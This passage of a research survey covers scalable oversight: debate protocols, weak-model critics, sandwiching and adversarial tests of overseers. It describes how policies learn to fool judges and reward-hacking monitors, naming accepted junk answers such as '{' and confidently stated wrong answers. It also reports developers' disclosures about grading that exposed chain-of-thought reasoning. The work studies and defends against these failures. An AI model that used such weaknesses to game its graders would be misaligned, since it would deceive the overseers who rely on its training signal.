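The direction is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. For example, if the estimator first says that a claim is 90% likely, but its probabilities for the supporting claims imply only 50%, a prover that had said "too high" earns −1 × (0.5 − 0.9), or 0.4, times the weight. The weight grows every round, so an estimator that lies early loses more when the lie is exposed than it had gained.

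In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator can judge that the number is almost certainly not prime, that exactly one of the ten claims is false, and that each claim is 90% likely to be true. These probabilities are consistent with one another. If the prover can't locate the factor either, the best it can do is pick a claim at random and challenge the 90% as too low. It gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten, so its average gain is zero. It also earns almost nothing in the first step, because the estimator has given its answer a probability near zero. The prover therefore no longer benefits from the obfuscated argument, even though nobody has found the false claim.

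#### What the guarantee assumes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do well on average against any dishonest prover. An honest prover can also do well, but only if it can correctly answer every smaller claim that might come up and its argument is stable.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only limited doubt about its conclusion. Suppose each supporting claim is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε. If 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, critics would have to overturn 10 of those 40, or a quarter, to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten necessary steps is less stable. If each step has a 10% chance of being the one mistake, the proof is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 10.

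The difference grows with the number of rounds, d, because training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal. Over three rounds, that is 64 debates when ρ is 4 and 1,000 when it is 10. If the only correct arguments available are less stable than the protocol allows for, the protocol rejects them because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. This is safer than accepting obfuscated arguments, but in training it would fail some good answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical proofs and keeping this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

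The estimator also has to run with a practical amount of computation. In the proof, it calls the prover's model many times, and the number of calls grows in proportion to q × 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of claims per round. The second factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, so practical debates would need very few claims per round. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it uses the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds something similar.

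The guarantee applies to average rewards, not to each verdict, and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy first. It also relies on the person's judgement in the last step, so it doesn't protect against mistakes that people make consistently. A revision from July 2026 corrects an error in the original main theorem, which had defined stability incorrectly. The work is theoretical and includes no experiments with language models.

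### Using criticism to revise answers

All these methods use criticism to grade answers. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to improve them instead. A weak model may not be able to determine whether a hard problem has been solved, but it can suggest checking a boundary case or looking for a missing condition. The stronger model can then use its own knowledge to act on the suggestion.

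In their training method, the strong model writes several answers, the weak model criticises each one, and the strong model revises it. A filter keeps a criticism only if the revised answer is correct and the criticism passes a further check for relevance and usefulness. The strong model then goes back over its original answer and learns to predict each next word as it would have after reading the criticism, but without seeing the criticism. After each pass through the training questions, the updated model writes new answers for the weak model to criticise.

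The gains were moderate. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions from GPQA, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The researchers used the same questions to track progress and to report the peak, so some of that peak gain may be luck.

The researchers had also tested the critics without any training. On 60 competition mathematics problems, criticism from a weak model that solved 40% of them alone raised a stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75%, a difference of two problems. On a harder set of GPQA questions, the strong model got at least one of 16 answers right for 83.8% of questions on its own and 90.4% with the critic. Bad criticism could cancel this benefit, as the figure was 83.3% when the researchers reused criticisms that had turned right answers into wrong ones.

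On IFEval, though, even these bad criticisms raised the figure from 77.8% to 88.0%, close to the 90.8% with ordinary criticism. Much of that gain may therefore come from giving the model a second attempt. None of the experiments had the model revise its answer without criticism.

#### Where the filter gets its answers

The filter needs the correct answer, even though the weak critic doesn't. For a multiple-choice science question, that means an answer key, which determines which criticisms the model learns from, though it doesn't determine what the model writes. Jin and colleagues present their method as suited to tasks where reliable labels are unavailable or too hard for a weak supervisor to provide, yet every criticism they train on has passed a test that requires such a label. They report no training run without the filter, so we can't tell from their results how well a weak critic would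 do alone.

The method changes what the policy can learn about the critic, because the policy isn't rewarded for avoiding criticism. If the critic overlooks a flaw, the policy gets no advice about it. Without an answer key, the danger would be bad advice, such as a false objection that the policy learns to follow.

A developer without an answer key could ask a model judge whether the revised answer is correct. The filter would then keep the criticisms that lead to answers the judge accepts, including wrong answers that convince it. Training would teach the policy to write as if it had received those criticisms, so the policy would again learn to make the kinds of errors the judge misses.

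## How can one tell that a critic is being fooled when there is no answer key?

A developer training a policy without an answer key can see what share of its answers the critic and judge accept. But this share rises when the answers improve and also when the policy learns what the critic misses. Zhou's judge, for example, ended up accepting 94% of answers when only about 20% were correct.

The critic's comments are just as ambiguous. It may report fewer flaws because the work has improved or because it is missing more of them. The developer needs evidence from outside the training loop. For example, reliable people could grade a random sample of the accepted answers, with far more care than went into the training labels. If they check 300 and find nothing wrong, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted answers contain an error these people would notice. On the hardest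 tasks, nobody knows which errors they would notice, so researchers test oversight methods on tasks that somebody can grade.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed such a test in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra called it sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. The less able group supervises the model with help from AI, and tries to match what the more able group would have achieved. For example, people who can't program might try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could.

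*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules in more detail. The less able group can't use any help from the experts, who only evaluate the result at the end. The experts' grades have to stay out of training because a developer wouldn't have such grades on a harder task, and because the policy could start to learn the experts' weaknesses.

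Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in which people answered multiple-choice questions after talking to an unreliable chatbot. One set came from specialised exams. The other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute time limit.

| | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
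| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The participants and the model did better together than either did alone, but the participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. When Bowman and colleagues combined the participants' votes, the answers with the highest possible confidence were correct 81% of the time on exam questions and 88% on story questions. Without an answer key, a supervisor would have little besides this confidence for judging the answers.

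The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so the experiment didn't test whether they could recognise a reliable method on their own. The results cover only four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who had beaten the model unaided. They also didn't train a model on the resulting answers, so no policy could learn the participants' weaknesses. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to a more open-ended task, in which a non-expert guides a model as it writes software requirements. The expert evaluates only the finished document.

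Experts can sometimes help even when none knows the correct answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a model's accuracy from specialists who can only say that an option is wrong. Suppose each question has four options, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A wrong answer then matches the ruled-out option a third of the time. If 10% of the model's answers match, about 30% are wrong.

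Training could make this calculation unreliable. If the policy learned to pick wrong options that no specialist can rule out, the matches would disappear and the policy's estimated accuracy would rise to 100%.

### Rewarding a policy for fooling its overseer

A sandwiching experiment can succeed by luck if the policy happens not to write answers that would exploit its overseer (the judge plus any help it receives). Different training settings or a longer run might have given a different result. One experiment reduces the role of luck by rewarding the policy for answers that the overseer scores highly but a more reliable reference overseer scores poorly.

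The task was a simplified version of the party game Codenames. The policy, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, received six good words and four bad words and gave a clue. A fixed program then guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue and stopped when it reached a bad word. The true score, which a computer could calculate exactly, was the number of good words guessed before that point.

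The overseers were also programs, and the researchers built flaws into them. A lazy overseer ignored two of the good words, and a negligent one ignored two of the bad words. A biased overseer considered every word but treated two of the bad words as only half as similar to the clue as they were. The researchers compared three ways of using these overseers:

- In direct grading, the overseer estimated the score from the clue alone.
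- In consultancy, the policy also listed the good words it expected the guesser to pick, and the overseer decided whether the guesser would pick them all.
- With critiques, a critic trained alongside the policy made three objections to that list. Each claimed that the guesser would pick a certain bad word before one of the listed words. The overseer rejected the list if it found any objection valid.

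In its simplest form, the reward for fooling the overseer is:

overseer's score + k × (overseer's score − reference score)

The constant k sets how much extra reward the policy gets for causing a disagreement. If k is 0.5 and both overseers give a clue 4 points, the reward is 4. If the reference gives it only 2 while the overseer still gives it 4, the reward rises to 5. The policy earns nothing extra when the overseer is right. The table shows the average number of good words the guesser found after training.

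| Method | Overseer | True score with ordinary reward | True score with reward for fooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grading | No flaws | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Direct grading | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Direct grading | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 | 2.38 |
| Critiques | Negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 |

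With the ordinary reward, the negligent overseer's policy did almost as well under direct grading as with critiques, a difference of 0.17 words. Rewarding the policy for fooling the overseer widened the difference to 1.14 words. A developer who tested only ordinary training could easily have missed how much safer critiques were for this overseer.

The negligent overseer's own scores showed little of the damage. Under direct grading, they averaged 4.22 with the ordinary reward and 4.00 with the reward for fooling the overseer, while the true score fell by more than a third.

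Critiques helped the negligent overseer because the critic named the bad words that the overseer would have ignored. They didn't correct the biased overseer, because it misjudged the critic's objections. With critiques and the reward for fooling the overseer, 65% of the biased overseer's verdicts were correct, compared with 91% of the negligent one's. Critiques also reduced the overseer's work from about nine word comparisons per clue to just over two, but training with them took more computation.

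#### What it means to survive the test

A policy's good answers are stronger evidence when it could have earned more by fooling its overseer. But the policy may just be bad at finding weaknesses. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes the same problem with image classifiers, where an attack can fail because the classifier is robust or because the attack is too weak. Developers can check for a weak attack by trying it on a system with a known weakness. The Codenames policy passes this check, since it learned to exploit the negligent overseer under direct grading.

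Even so, the language model missed weaknesses that a simple search found. The search sampled clues at random and kept those with the highest reward. When it was rewarded for fooling the biased overseer aided by critiques, its true score fell to 1.16, compared with 2.40 for the language model. When the negligent overseer had critiques, the search scored 3.07 with or without the reward for fooling it, which is much stronger evidence that critiques had fixed that overseer's flaw.

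The game makes a critic's job unusually easy because the overseer can test each objection with one comparison, and the most damaging valid objection always names the bad word that determines the true score. In a review of a research plan, a critic can make a false objection that sounds convincing and is hard to check. The results are therefore better evidence that the testing method works than that critics work in general.

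The test also needs a reference overseer, so developers have to run it on tasks where they can get one. They could ask a model to forecast past political events, give the overseer only the information available before the events, and give the reference overseer the outcomes. They would then have to argue that the overseer's weaknesses on this task are like its weaknesses on the task they care about.

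Developers can also test an overseer without an answer key by training two copies of a policy to earn high grades while contradicting each other. If both succeed, at least one must be fooling the overseer. The overseer might still be pushing both copies towards the same mistake if they fail.

### Planting flaws

It takes less work to insert known flaws into answers, as McAleese and colleagues did when they trained CriticGPT, and count how many the critic reports. Suppose the critic catches 90 of 100 planted flaws and also correctly reports 45 flaws that were already in the answers. If it catches these natural flaws as often as planted ones, there were about 50, and it missed five. But if natural flaws are harder to find and it catches only 30% of them, there were 150, and it missed 105.

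As training changes the policy's flaws, a fixed set of planted flaws can become less representative of them. The critic could then keep catching 90% of the planted flaws while missing most of the policy's new ones. Developers can plant flaws like those in the policy's latest answers, but only after somebody has noticed those flaws.

Test designers may also choose flaws that are easy to score. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether 12 experts would notice false scores from an AI judge of teaching videos. Each false score differed from the original by at least two points, and the researchers left out cases where the experts had no clear consensus. These choices made it easier to tell whether an expert had caught an error, but they excluded the small and debatable errors that a policy is more likely to get past a judge.

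### Keeping a second judge out of training

Developers can also have a second judge grade the policy's answers and keep those grades out of training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a model is more likely to exploit a helper that supplies its training signal than one whose output is largely independent of the training goal. If the training judge accepts more answers over time and the second judge doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge.

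If the training judge and the outside judge both accept more answers, they may be making the same mistakes. Suppose 80% of a policy's answers are wrong, the training judge accepts everything, and the outside judge accepts all the correct answers and 85% of the wrong ones. The larger judge that Zhou kept out of training accepted wrong answers at that same rate. The two judges would then disagree on only 12% of answers, so the developer could mistake a serious failure for a minor disagreement.

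A larger or newer judge isn't necessarily a better check on the critic. Lyu and colleagues tested how often judges accept an answer consisting only of an opening brace, "{". A fine-tuned judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted it on 63% of problems, while a newer Qwen model with 35 billion parameters accepted it on about 85%. But the Qwen model accepted the words "Thought process:" alone on only 3% of problems, compared with 61% for the smaller judge. The Qwen model would therefore be a good check on whether the smaller judge is being fooled by "Thought process:", but a bad check for the brace.

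The outside judge can also lose its independence gradually. If a developer trains twenty policies and releases the one this judge prefers, the judge's errors influence which policy is released, even though no policy trained on its grades. Best-of-N sampling has the same problem, except that it selects among answers instead of whole policies.

### Auditing the judge before training

The exposure measure combines how often the policy writes a pattern with how often the judge wrongly accepts it, so developers can calculate it before training. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy for each set of problems, about 5% as many as a training run produces. They also tested each pattern on the judge with 471 problems. The patterns contained no real mathematics, so the researchers could tell without checking any reasoning that the judge was wrong to accept them. A subtle flaw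 in a proof would take much more work to check.

The audit predicted which pattern a policy would exploit first, but it can miss a pattern that takes over later. In three of four runs with two planted patterns, the second had replaced the first by step 300. The second pattern's exposure before training was between 0.89 and 1.46, while no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 had taken hold in the main runs. Once the first pattern filled most of the policy's output, the judge's higher acceptance rate for the second mattered more than how rare the second had been at the start.

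Fixing the predicted weakness may also delay exploitation only briefly. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues had the judge reject the pattern that the policy had exploited first in an earlier run. The policy exploited another pattern instead, 10 to 20 steps later than before. Developers would therefore need to repeat the audit as the policy changes, and could still miss patterns that weren't on their list.

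### What AI developers have disclosed

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists reward hacking among the risks the company evaluated. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, gives much more detail about the company's checks on training.

Before training, Anthropic checked the model's training environments (the tasks and the methods for grading them) for ways to earn an undeserved reward. It found and fixed many problems but missed others, and didn't measure how well the process worked. During training, an automated monitor looked for reward hacking. Anthropic tested a key part of the monitor on examples of known reward hacks, a form of planted-flaw test. For about 90% of these hacks, the monitor caught the hack often enough that Anthropic would have rated the issue severe if it had appeared in training.

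One hack that the monitor didn't reliably catch was a wrong answer stated so confidently that a model grader accepted it. This is the failure that matters most for critics. It is hard to detect, both for the grader and for whoever checks the training, because catching it requires knowing that the answer is wrong.

Anthropic doesn't train directly on its monitors' verdicts. When a monitor or an audit finds a problem, the company builds a separate test that recreates the problem, tries fixes on that test, and gets the training data for the fix from another source. This keeps the original monitor useful as an independent check, although Anthropic acknowledges that the findings still influence training indirectly.

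The same document reports a mistake that may have weakened another check. In about 8% of the training episodes, the code that calculated the reward had access to the model's written reasoning. Developers read this reasoning for signs that a model is trying to please the grader instead of doing the task. If the reasoning affects the reward, training may favour reasoning that looks good to a grader over reasoning that reveals such aims. Anthropic didn't know how much the error had affected the model.

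Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, criticised Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). It pointed out that the error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed, and that Opus 4.6 had been through a separate error of the same kind. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists exposure of the reasoning to grading pressure among the problems that Anthropic disclosed in August.

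OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had seen models' reasoning during training, and presented evidence that this hadn't made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. An outside reviewer at Redwood mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. After a July 2026 security incident involving its agents, OpenAI said it was making wider use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders can catch misconduct that a check of the final result would miss, but the policy can learn what they miss too if their grades become training labels.

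In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said its auditing before release had also given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour involved, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted limits.
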